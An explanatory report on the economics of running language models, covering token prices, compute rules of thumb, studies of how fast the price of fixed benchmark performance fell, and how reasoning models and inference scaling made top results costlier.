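# Falling inference prices and rising inference compute, 2022 to 2025

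## What it costs to run a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by having the program predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. The program can then answer questions, write code or summarise documents. Most developers rent out their models over the internet. A customer sends text, the model produces a reply, and the customer pays by the amount of text processed.

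Between 2022 and 2025, the price of any given level of performance fell steeply. From late 2024, developers also began selling reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so the best available answers took far more computation than before and cost more. Both changes affect who can get access to a given capability. They also matter for laws that single out models by the computation used to train them, because those laws don't count the computation used to answer.

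### Tokens and their prices

Models read and write in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that a token of English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. This conversion is rough because two models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the ratio of tokens to words also varies by language.

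Developers quote one price per million input tokens (the text the customer sends) and another per million output tokens (the text the model writes). In November 2026 OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 for input and $40 for output, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement gave the same prices for its top model. OpenAI's rate card for business customers listed the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50, one-eightieth as much. Output costs more because a model can process a whole input at once but must write its reply one token at a time.

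A single model can have several prices. OpenAI's *Pricing* page of September 2026 lists GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens at the standard rate, $25 for customers willing to wait for a batch job, and $100 in fast mode.

Reasoning models also generate tokens for their intermediate steps. OpenAI bills these tokens as output although they don't appear in the answer, so a two-line reply can incur a charge for thousands of tokens.

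### Training once, running many times

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides a model's life into three stages. In pre-training the model learns to predict text, in post-training the developer refines it (for instance by rewarding good answers), and in deployment customers use it. The first two stages are called training, and running the trained model to produce an answer is called inference.

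Both are commonly measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. A FLOP count is a total, though it is easily confused with a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week at that rate adds up to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Two rules of thumb turn a model's size into operations:

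training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Both estimates go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025) explains the factors. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training needs the same forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter.

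The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which, unlike dense models, use only some of their parameters for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the first rule. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times too much, and would wrongly put the model above the European Union's compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission (2025) avoids this error in its guidelines for model providers by offering the formula, with total parameters, only for dense models.

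DeepSeek priced the training run at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments. The developer pays that once, but it also pays a small amount for every answer, and there is no limit to how many answers customers request. When the two rules are set equal, the parameters cancel, so inference overtakes training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that means 44 trillion tokens, or about 89 billion answers of 500 tokens each, ignoring input tokens. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) cites a figure of a billion ChatGPT messages a day, and a model with that traffic would produce 89 billion answers in about three months. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) reports that cumulative inference costs had by then reached initial training costs, and in some cases passed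 them.

A model that takes little compute to run may have taken a lot to train for its size, because developers can train a smaller model on more text until it matches a larger one. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, considered a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Training a 7-billion-parameter model to that quality takes more compute, but the smaller model then uses less for each token it processes, and total compute falls by 17 percent.

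### From operations to dollars

The second rule counts arithmetic, and arithmetic is only part of what a provider pays for. Before a chip can compute with the parameters it has to read them from memory, and one reading can serve many customers at once. Providers therefore group requests into batches. In Erdil's simplest case (one chip, a dense model, short texts) the chip time per token is whichever of these is larger:

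- the time to read all the parameters, divided by the number of requests in the batch;
- the time to perform the 2 × parameters operations.

When a model processes few requests at once, reading its weights from memory takes most of the time, and doubling the batch halves the cost per token. Beyond a certain batch size, arithmetic takes most of the time, and a larger batch no longer lowers the cost per token. The cost per token can therefore fall simply because more people use the model.

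Epoch AI calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta lets anyone download, takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to generate a million tokens. On Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and running at their rated peak, that would cost 22 cents. Companies that hosted the model charged an average of $3.50 per million output tokens, sixteen times as much. If they made no profit, their chips were running at about 6 percent of peak, and any profit they did make would explain part of the gap. The price alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from low chip utilization and how much from profit, so a falling price does not by itself prove that the model takes less computation to run.

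The rule is also less accurate for long texts. The model has to relate each new token to the tokens before it, a step called attention that takes more computation as the text gets longer. The 2020 paper left attention out because it took little computation for the models and text lengths studied. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) also leaves it out, but warns of the omission and adds that memory limits dominate in larger or sparsely activated models. Epoch AI estimated that a query to OpenAI's GPT-4o takes about 0.3 watt-hours with a short input, 2.5 with an input of 10,000 tokens and almost 40 with 100,000. Increasing the input tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, therefore takes about 16 times as much energy.

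### Tokens used times price per token

For a customer the whole matter comes down to one line:

cost of an answer = tokens used × price per token

Strictly, the total cost is the sum of the input and output costs, which are calculated separately. This table compares a plain answer of 500 output tokens with a reasoning answer of 20,000, first at $10 per million output tokens and then at $1, after a tenfold price fall. All the prices are invented for illustration.

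| Price per million tokens | 500-token answer | 20,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.005 | $0.20 |
| $1 | $0.0005 | $0.02 |

After the tenfold cut in token prices, a customer who keeps using the short answer pays a tenth of what it used to cost. Switching to the long answer, which uses forty times as many tokens, brings the bill to $0.02, four times what the short answer cost before the cut.

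How many more tokens a reasoning model generates than a non-reasoning model varies a great deal with the task. In an informal Epoch AI test on ordinary chats, the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini generated about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Each o3-mini token cost 44 percent as much as a GPT-4o token, so an o3-mini answer cost about 10 percent more. The 2.5 figure is weak evidence because the sample was small and came from one person's chats, and hard problems can produce much longer chains of reasoning. According to OpenAI's rate card, raising a model's reasoning setting doesn't change its price per token but can change the number of tokens and therefore the total price.

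Researchers track the cost of running a language model in more than one way. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which any model on sale reaches a given benchmark score. If that price is per token, it doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens the model needs. Benchmark run cost does, because it multiplies the price per token by the number of tokens a model uses to complete a benchmark. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) prefers it for that reason in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* also divides by accuracy, which gives the cost of a correct answer. If a $0.20 answer is right half the time, a correct answer costs $0.40.

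### Benchmarks as a stand-in for capability

Researchers can only say that a level of performance got cheaper if they hold that level fixed. Nobody has a direct measure of what a model can do, so they use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers or automatic checks. They can give the same benchmark to a model from 2023 and a model from 2025. Six benchmarks come up repeatedly.

- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.
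- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists answer correctly and most other educated people get wrong, even with web access.
- AIME is an American contest for strong high-school mathematicians, with 15 problems per paper and a whole number as the answer to each.
- SWE-bench Verified takes 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects and asks for a code change that passes the project's tests.
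- FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, some at research level.
- ARC-AGI, in its versions up to 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the model to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Benchmark scores can overstate a model's skill because models train on text from the internet, which includes many test questions, sometimes with their solutions. If a small, cheap model scores well because its training data included the questions, the fixed-capability price appears to drop further than it really did. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI withhold questions to guard against this, and each year's AIME is a clean test only for models whose training ended before the contest.

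Benchmarks are also narrow. They favour short, self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, and a high score on one is only a limited guide to performance on another. DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU and 59.1 on GPQA. Its developer reports that it beat GPT-4o on factual questions in Chinese but trailed it on those in English. Whether it counts as a cheap equivalent of GPT-4o therefore depends on the test, and a buyer who needs it for a different task may not be able to tell from either one.

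Reasoning models further weakened the link between a model and its score. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart, which Ord reproduces, showing that the model's accuracy on hard mathematics rose with the computation used for each answer. A reasoning model's score means little unless readers know how many tokens the model used to achieve it.

### Four releases

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. In September 2026, OpenAI still listed a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens.

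On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. Its list price was $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. An output token cost no more than one from GPT-4, but o1's answers were expensive because they were long.

DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. It is a reasoning model of the same size as DeepSeek-V3, and *LLMs4All* (2025) rates its reasoning as on par with o1's. DeepSeek published the parameters, so other companies could run the model and sell access to it.

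## Price records: how fast a fixed level of performance got cheaper

Developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Nearly all of the decline in the price of a given level of performance came from new models that matched an older model's score for less money. Researchers therefore track this fixed-capability price, and they usually give its decline as a factor. A fall of 10 times a year means the price is a tenth of what it was twelve months earlier.

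### The cheapest model at each date

An early record came from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) used old prices from the Internet Archive, averaged each model's input and output price, and tracked the cheapest model with an MMLU score of at least 42. In November 2021 only GPT-3 qualified, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a hosting company sold Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first model to reach, in March 2023, the price fell about 62-fold in 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year.

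A score of 42 is low, since random guessing among MMLU's four options gets about 25. Appenzeller also relied on this one benchmark, and he acknowledges that developers can train on its questions. On the other hand, he searched only OpenAI, Anthropic and Llama models, so he may have missed cheaper ones.

Epoch AI used a similar method in 2025 on six benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA Diamond, a programming test and a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Each time a model set a record on a benchmark, Epoch used its score as a threshold. It then picked out each later model that met the threshold at a lower price than any earlier model that met it. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices, which assumes that the price falls by the same percentage every month. Epoch left out reasoning models because their high token counts make price per token misleading.

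Across Epoch's trend lines, the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. When Epoch excluded data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200.

At GPT-3's level on MMLU, Epoch's prices fell from $60 to $0.07 by October 2024, again about 10 times a year, so the two records agree where they overlap. The very high rates come from short series. Epoch's steepest line, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, runs through four prices over seven months of 2024: $7.50, $6.00, $2.19 and $0.12. That is a fall of about 60-fold, and the rate of "900 times a year" extrapolates that pace to a full year. The rate also depends heavily on the last price, which comes from a single model, Microsoft's small Phi 4.

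### GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond

One of Epoch's longer series shows how much the method affects the measured price decline. The table lists the models that matched or beat GPT-4's score of 33 percent on GPQA Diamond at a new low price. Epoch averages input and output prices with a three-to-one weighting, so GPT-4's input price of $30 and output price of $60 become $37.50.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
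|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

The price fell 312-fold in the 640 days from the first data point to the last, or about 26-fold per year (312^(365/640)). The fitted line falls from $53.03 to $0.08 over the same period, which gives the rate Epoch published, about 40-fold per year.

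The end-to-end rate uses only the first and last of the six prices, while the line is fitted to all six. Most of the drop happened in the middle of the period. The actual price was well above the line in November 2023 and February 2024 and well below it by May, which makes the line steeper. The line therefore starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

Both rates average over a very uneven record. The price fell twelvefold within about a week in early 2024, when Claude 3 Haiku came out, and then hardly moved between May and December. Haiku scored exactly 33, and Epoch puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at around 3 points, so Haiku might have missed the threshold on another run. That would have changed when the price fell but not the final price, because Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 39 and came out two months later at an even lower price.

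### Pricing the whole benchmark run

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (*The Price of Progress*, 2026, first published in November 2025) measured the cost of running a benchmark instead of the price per token, so that they could include reasoning models. They multiplied the number of tokens Epoch recorded for each run by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and their benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, a set of mock AIME exams and SWE-bench Verified.

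They then fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

log(price of a run) = a + b × performance + c × time

Performance here is the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)). The coefficient c measures how the price changed over time for models with the same score. The main analysis excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Fall per year | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
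|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.68 to 32.2 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the best models rose.

A factor below 1 means the price went up. The interval for SWE-bench Verified therefore runs from a 32-fold yearly fall to a yearly rise of almost half, so the data are consistent with no fall at all in the cost of a given level of coding skill. The estimate uses only thirteen data points, and the prices behind them are less certain than the others because coding runs reuse a lot of stored input, which providers sell at a discount, and the team had only the current discounted prices.

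Other coding tests show a clear and much faster decline. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* uses two of them, and halving every two months is a 64-fold drop per year. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of matching the June 2023 GPT-4 fell from about $0.60 to $0.0014. So coding probably did get cheaper, though the rate seems to depend heavily on the test.

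The estimated rate also depends on which models are counted. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model in their data, prices fell more slowly, by a factor of 3.8 a year on GPQA Diamond and 7.0 on the mock AIME. They suggest that many developers were optimising for something other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed. The headline range of 5 to 10 times a year therefore applies to customers who choose the cheapest model that meets their needs.

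### Why the estimates disagree

Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the gap between their figures and Epoch's to the unit of price, but the unit seems to matter less than one might expect. Epoch re-estimated six of its trends using the cost of the whole evaluation, and in the worst case this halved the estimated price decline, from a factor of 400 a year to 200. That check didn't cover reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla included them and found that the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, fell by a median factor of 73 a year.

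His figure is the median of several trends, one for each score on the index, and it depends heavily on that choice of average. When he instead gave more weight to the trends with the smallest statistical error, the average was 32,000 times a year, mostly because one trend began with the expensive o1. Without that trend, the weighted average was 27 times a year.

The unit could matter more for customers who use mostly output tokens, as is typical with reasoning models. Epoch's prices give three quarters of the weight to input tokens, and an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices. These customers would therefore have seen a smaller decline than Epoch's blended price suggests.

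The estimates may also differ because they cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Epoch's data reach back to the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Yet Epoch found faster declines after January 2024. These two points may be compatible, because the steepest drop in the GPQA series came between November 2023 and May 2024, and Gundlach and colleagues' prices begin in April 2024, after most of that drop. Their data also run nine months longer than Epoch's.

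The main GPQA estimate in *The Price of Progress* also uses far more data: 53 prices, compared with four to nine for each of Epoch's trend lines. With so few points, one unusually cheap model can change a yearly rate severalfold.

How fast the price fell probably depends most on the level of performance. When Gundlach and colleagues split GPQA Diamond into bands of scores, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 a year in the lowest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that prices also fell faster for newly reached levels, by a factor of 75 a year when models had just reached a level and 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

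This would explain much of the disagreement. Each of Epoch's series starts on the day a model set a record, so it captures the steep early part of the decline. A regression across all performance levels mixes new levels with old ones and gives a lower rate. Neither is wrong, but the high rates are more relevant to someone who wants to know when today's best performance will become cheap, while someone who already uses an old, cheap model can expect the low ones.

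### What made models cheaper

Part of the decline came from better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A gain of 1.49 times a year explains only a small part of a 5- or 10-fold fall in prices.

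Smaller models contributed more. Appenzeller notes that by late 2024 a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model from three years earlier, largely because its developer had trained it on far more text. The small model needs 1/175 as much arithmetic per token, by the rule of two operations per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrank by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

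Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is another way to get the same performance from fewer parameters. Mixture-of-experts designs also reduce the computation for each token.

Providers also found cheaper ways to run a model of a given size. They can store each parameter with fewer bits, which reduces the data read from memory and simplifies the arithmetic. Appenzeller expected that moving from 16 bits to 4 would improve performance at least fourfold. Better serving software can also save the intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't recompute them, or use a small model to draft several tokens that the large model then checks together.

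Competition also pushes prices down. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, and when several companies sell the same model, none of them can charge much more than the others. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, searched 60 price records for the date when the trend changed most and found it was May 2024. That month, DeepSeek-V2 entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5, compared with $30 for GPT-4. Du concludes that competition then replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices.

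The date fits the steep part of the GPQA series. But a price war and a more efficient model would both cause a sudden drop in recorded prices, so the timing isn't evidence for one over the other. Epoch looked for signs of shrinking profit margins and found no clear evidence.

### Separating algorithms from chips and competition

Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure these causes one at a time. They began with only open-weight models, assuming that hosts charge close to what the models cost to run. If so, the trend in open-weight prices excludes the effect of shrinking profits. The price of a benchmark run on these models fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for GPQA Diamond and 4.7 a year for the mock AIME.

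Next they removed the effect of cheaper chips. They assumed that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing fell by 30 percent a year, so they divided the yearly rates by 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. This left factors of 3.2 and 3.3 a year, which they attribute to algorithms, with 90 percent intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9.

The hardware step contains a small error. The 30 percent comes from a 2024 Epoch estimate, whose title describes it as a yearly improvement in performance per dollar. That means dividing by 1.3, which would leave about 3.6. Epoch's current figure of 49 percent would leave about 3.1. The result stays near 3 either way, and the uncertainty in the price trend is much larger than the disagreement about chips. Timing may also affect this step, since providers keep running older chips after better ones go on sale.

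Much more depends on the assumption about open-weight prices. It requires only that hosts' profit margins stayed roughly constant, not that they were zero. If margins shrank between 2024 and 2025, some of the price drop attributed to algorithmic progress came from competition. When a reader questioned the assumption in the earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts probably set their prices for fast service rather than the lowest cost. They hoped that using the cheapest host for each model would reduce the problem. Savings from larger batches would also count as algorithmic progress here.

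When the team included all open-weight models for GPQA Diamond, not only the best value ones, the price fell by a factor of just 1.2 a year, less than the improvement in chips alone. The earlier analysis, which used a harder version of MMLU, gave estimates from about 3 to 12, depending on the method. A factor of 3 a year is therefore a reasonable central estimate for the most efficient open-weight models, with a wide margin on both sides. In this calculation, "algorithms" covers everything except chips and competition, including smaller models, distillation, lower precision and better serving software.

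To estimate the effect of competition, the team compared price declines across all models with those among open-weight models alone. By their figures, prices across all models fell 1.2 times as fast as open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 times as fast on the mock AIME. The uncertainty intervals overlap so much that the effect of competition could be anything from negligible to about as large as that of algorithms.

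### Prices in 2026

The lowest cost of reaching a fixed score continued to fall into 2026, though some other prices did not. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that it has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 per year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. His estimate is based on the cost of completing the benchmark, so it includes the cost of long reasoning chains.

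In early 2025, a 75 percent score on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Roodman and Bye report that less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question. The price fell by a factor of 725, or a factor of about 80 per year, which is close to the usual rate they find for a newly reached level of performance.

Zhu instead measured the list price per token across the whole market. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one scale of capability and estimated how the price of a given level of capability changed. That price fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, a factor of only 1.7. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when developers released cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini. There was no measurable fall from January to July 2026.

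This decline is slower partly because Zhu counts expensive models as well as the cheapest ones, though even the cheapest models' prices fell more slowly in his data than the other studies suggest. His index also leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens. He tried to measure the price per completed task and couldn't establish a decline, but his data covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest costs in Epoch's data.

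Zhu's results also indicate how much benchmark contamination might matter. Of the ten benchmarks that tie his scale together, six showed patterns consistent with models having trained on the questions. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models but roughly halved the measured price decline under two of his three statistical methods. The other studies use several of the same kinds of tests, so their rates of decline may be too high for the same reason.

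## Experiments and running costs: how the best answers got dearer

While each fixed level of performance got cheaper, the best available performance got more expensive. Much of the increase came from inference scaling, which means getting better results from the same model by using more inference compute on each task. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* describes this as running the model harder, for instance by having it write a long chain of thought or produce several answers.

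### Longer chains and repeated attempts

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so it can do more computation on a hard question only by writing more tokens. Each intermediate step becomes part of the text the model reads before it writes the next one. The model can therefore split a problem into parts, build on earlier results and revise a step that turned out to be wrong.

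Long chains help only if the model uses them well. Developers train it to do so with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems that a computer can mark, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model it was probably built from. At the same chain length, the reasoning model scored only slightly higher. Most of its improvement came from chains about 30 times as long.

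The other method is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem 20 percent of the time would have an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, at ten times the cost. More attempts don't help with a problem the model never solves. The customer also needs a way to find the right answer among the ten. Tests can do this for code, and a proof checker can do it for formal proofs. Without such a check, the customer can take the most frequent answer, but this fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

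### The o1 chart

In September 2024, OpenAI published o1 with two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used for each answer. As Ord reads them, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 percent to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 percent to 66 percent.

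OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. Ord inferred the hundredfold range from the logarithmic scale, and a later version of the chart with relative numbers confirmed it. Since those numbers are only relative, the chart doesn't show how much compute an 80 percent score took.

The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30 percentage points to the score, so returns diminish. A model that scored 20 percent at 1 cent per answer would need 10 cents to reach 50 percent and a dollar to reach 80 percent.

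The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that going from 20 to 80 percent through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more compute. Calculating from his rounded percentages gives about 4,000 times. OpenAI's training graph for o3, o1's successor, is closer to his estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

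Jean-Stanislas Denain, replying to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), objects that these slopes come from few data points and notes that a better training method can change the slope greatly. In a much smaller-scale experiment he cites, one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another. The inference estimate is better supported, because Ord found a similar slope for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another AIME test and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. He adds that on some other tests, scores rise more slowly or level off below 80 percent.

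Reinforcement learning needs large increases in compute to improve a model, but these increases added little to total training compute while it made up a tiny part of training. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount, and it improves the model as much as tripling the tokens in every answer would. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord therefore expects developers to rely more on inference for further gains, which would make the best answers even more expensive.

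### Trading training compute for inference compute

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how far inference compute can replace training compute. According to Ruiloba Portilla, they found that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold and keep similar performance by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

Ruiloba Portilla checked this in August 2026 against published benchmark runs, including those of reasoning models. He grouped the runs by training compute and tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million.

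He describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, or about 25 times as many tokens, but his token counts give a ratio of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the 2023 range.

But these figures count tokens, and a larger model uses more computation per token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a model's size grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. On that assumption, the model with ten times the training compute uses about 3.2 times as many operations per token. The smaller model's 14.4 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Replacing training with extra inference may therefore take less computation than either token figure suggests. The calculation is rough because the training compute of most closed models is an estimate.

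On all four benchmarks Ruiloba Portilla examined, and in every half-year period, scores rose with token count, but increasingly slowly, and eventually levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks their scores also kept rising up to higher token counts. Models with more training compute still did better at any given token count. These results cover single runs, so they don't show how far repeated attempts could raise a score.

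Gains from extra tokens also vary by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released together. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the same proportional increase in tokens raised the larger model's score 5.15 times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools while helping a simulated customer, the smaller model gained more.

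Each of these slopes comes from only two reasoning settings, low and high, so the exact ratio is weak evidence. But the larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. A small model with a large token budget may therefore match a larger one on moderately hard tasks but still fall behind on the hardest.

### What a record score costs

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running each of their three benchmarks on the best-scoring model at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. They attribute the increase to larger models and longer reasoning.

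In one of the most expensive cases, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run the high-compute version of o3 on ARC-AGI's grid puzzles.

Gundlach and colleagues use an example to explain how costs can rise while prices fall. If the price of inference falls to a tenth, but raising the best score by one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one did. For instance, if the old record cost $10, a customer can now get that score for $1, while the new record costs $100. Another tenfold price cut would bring the new record down to $10, but by then another model may have set a more expensive one.

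The extra spending coincided with faster progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The top score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, while models without reasoning have gained 6 points a year. Some of the difference comes from better training, so it can't all be credited to inference compute.

Independent testers face higher costs too. The price of reaching a given score fell quickly, but the average cost of running a benchmark in Gundlach and colleagues' data stayed flat or rose, and a run of SWE-bench Verified on some models cost thousands of dollars. According to Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, this creates a problem for anyone trying to prepare for new capabilities, because testing what the best models can do is getting more expensive while the same capabilities soon become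 cheap enough for many people to use.

### How much progress came from higher spending

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with higher spending. They measured how quickly scores rose over time, then measured it again with the cost of running the benchmark held fixed. If the second rate is much lower, much of the improvement is associated with higher spending.

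The table gives both rates as the yearly increase in the log-odds of a correct answer. "Price-efficient" models are the best-value ones the team used for its main price estimates, and "record holders" had the highest score of any model at the time.

| Benchmark | Models | Data points | Yearly gain | Yearly gain at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Price-efficient | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
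| GPQA Diamond | Record holders | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mock AIME | Price-efficient | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Mock AIME | Record holders | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Price-efficient | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record holders | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

Among price-efficient models, the GPQA result supports the claim. A gain of 1.30 would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 79 percent in a year, while a gain of 0.68 would raise it to about 66 percent. Even here, the link between spending and performance may not be causal. At any one date, the more expensive models are often larger and better trained, so the regression may overstate the effect of spending.

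Among the record holders on GPQA, holding cost fixed makes no difference. This doesn't show that spending was unimportant, because there are only seven data points and time alone explains 97 percent of the variation in their scores. So the "half" applies to efficient models at all price levels, but the data don't show that it applies to the record holders.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that the GPQA frontier advanced 48 percent faster than cost-adjusted progress. They get this figure by comparing the record holders' unadjusted rate of 1.00 with the price-efficient models' adjusted rate of 0.68, so part of the gap could come from differences between the two groups of models.

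Higher spending seems to have mattered less on the other two benchmarks. On the mock AIME, models costing $0.10 a run scored about as well as models costing $1.00 had three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of an answer. This is in some tension with Ord's finding that reinforcement learning helps mostly by making longer chains of reasoning useful, because longer chains cost more.

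### Does the higher cost last?

Unlike training, inference costs the developer money with every answer. Ord argues that if a result needs 30 times as much inference compute, the developer must pay 30 times as much each time a customer wants that result, no matter how many customers it has.

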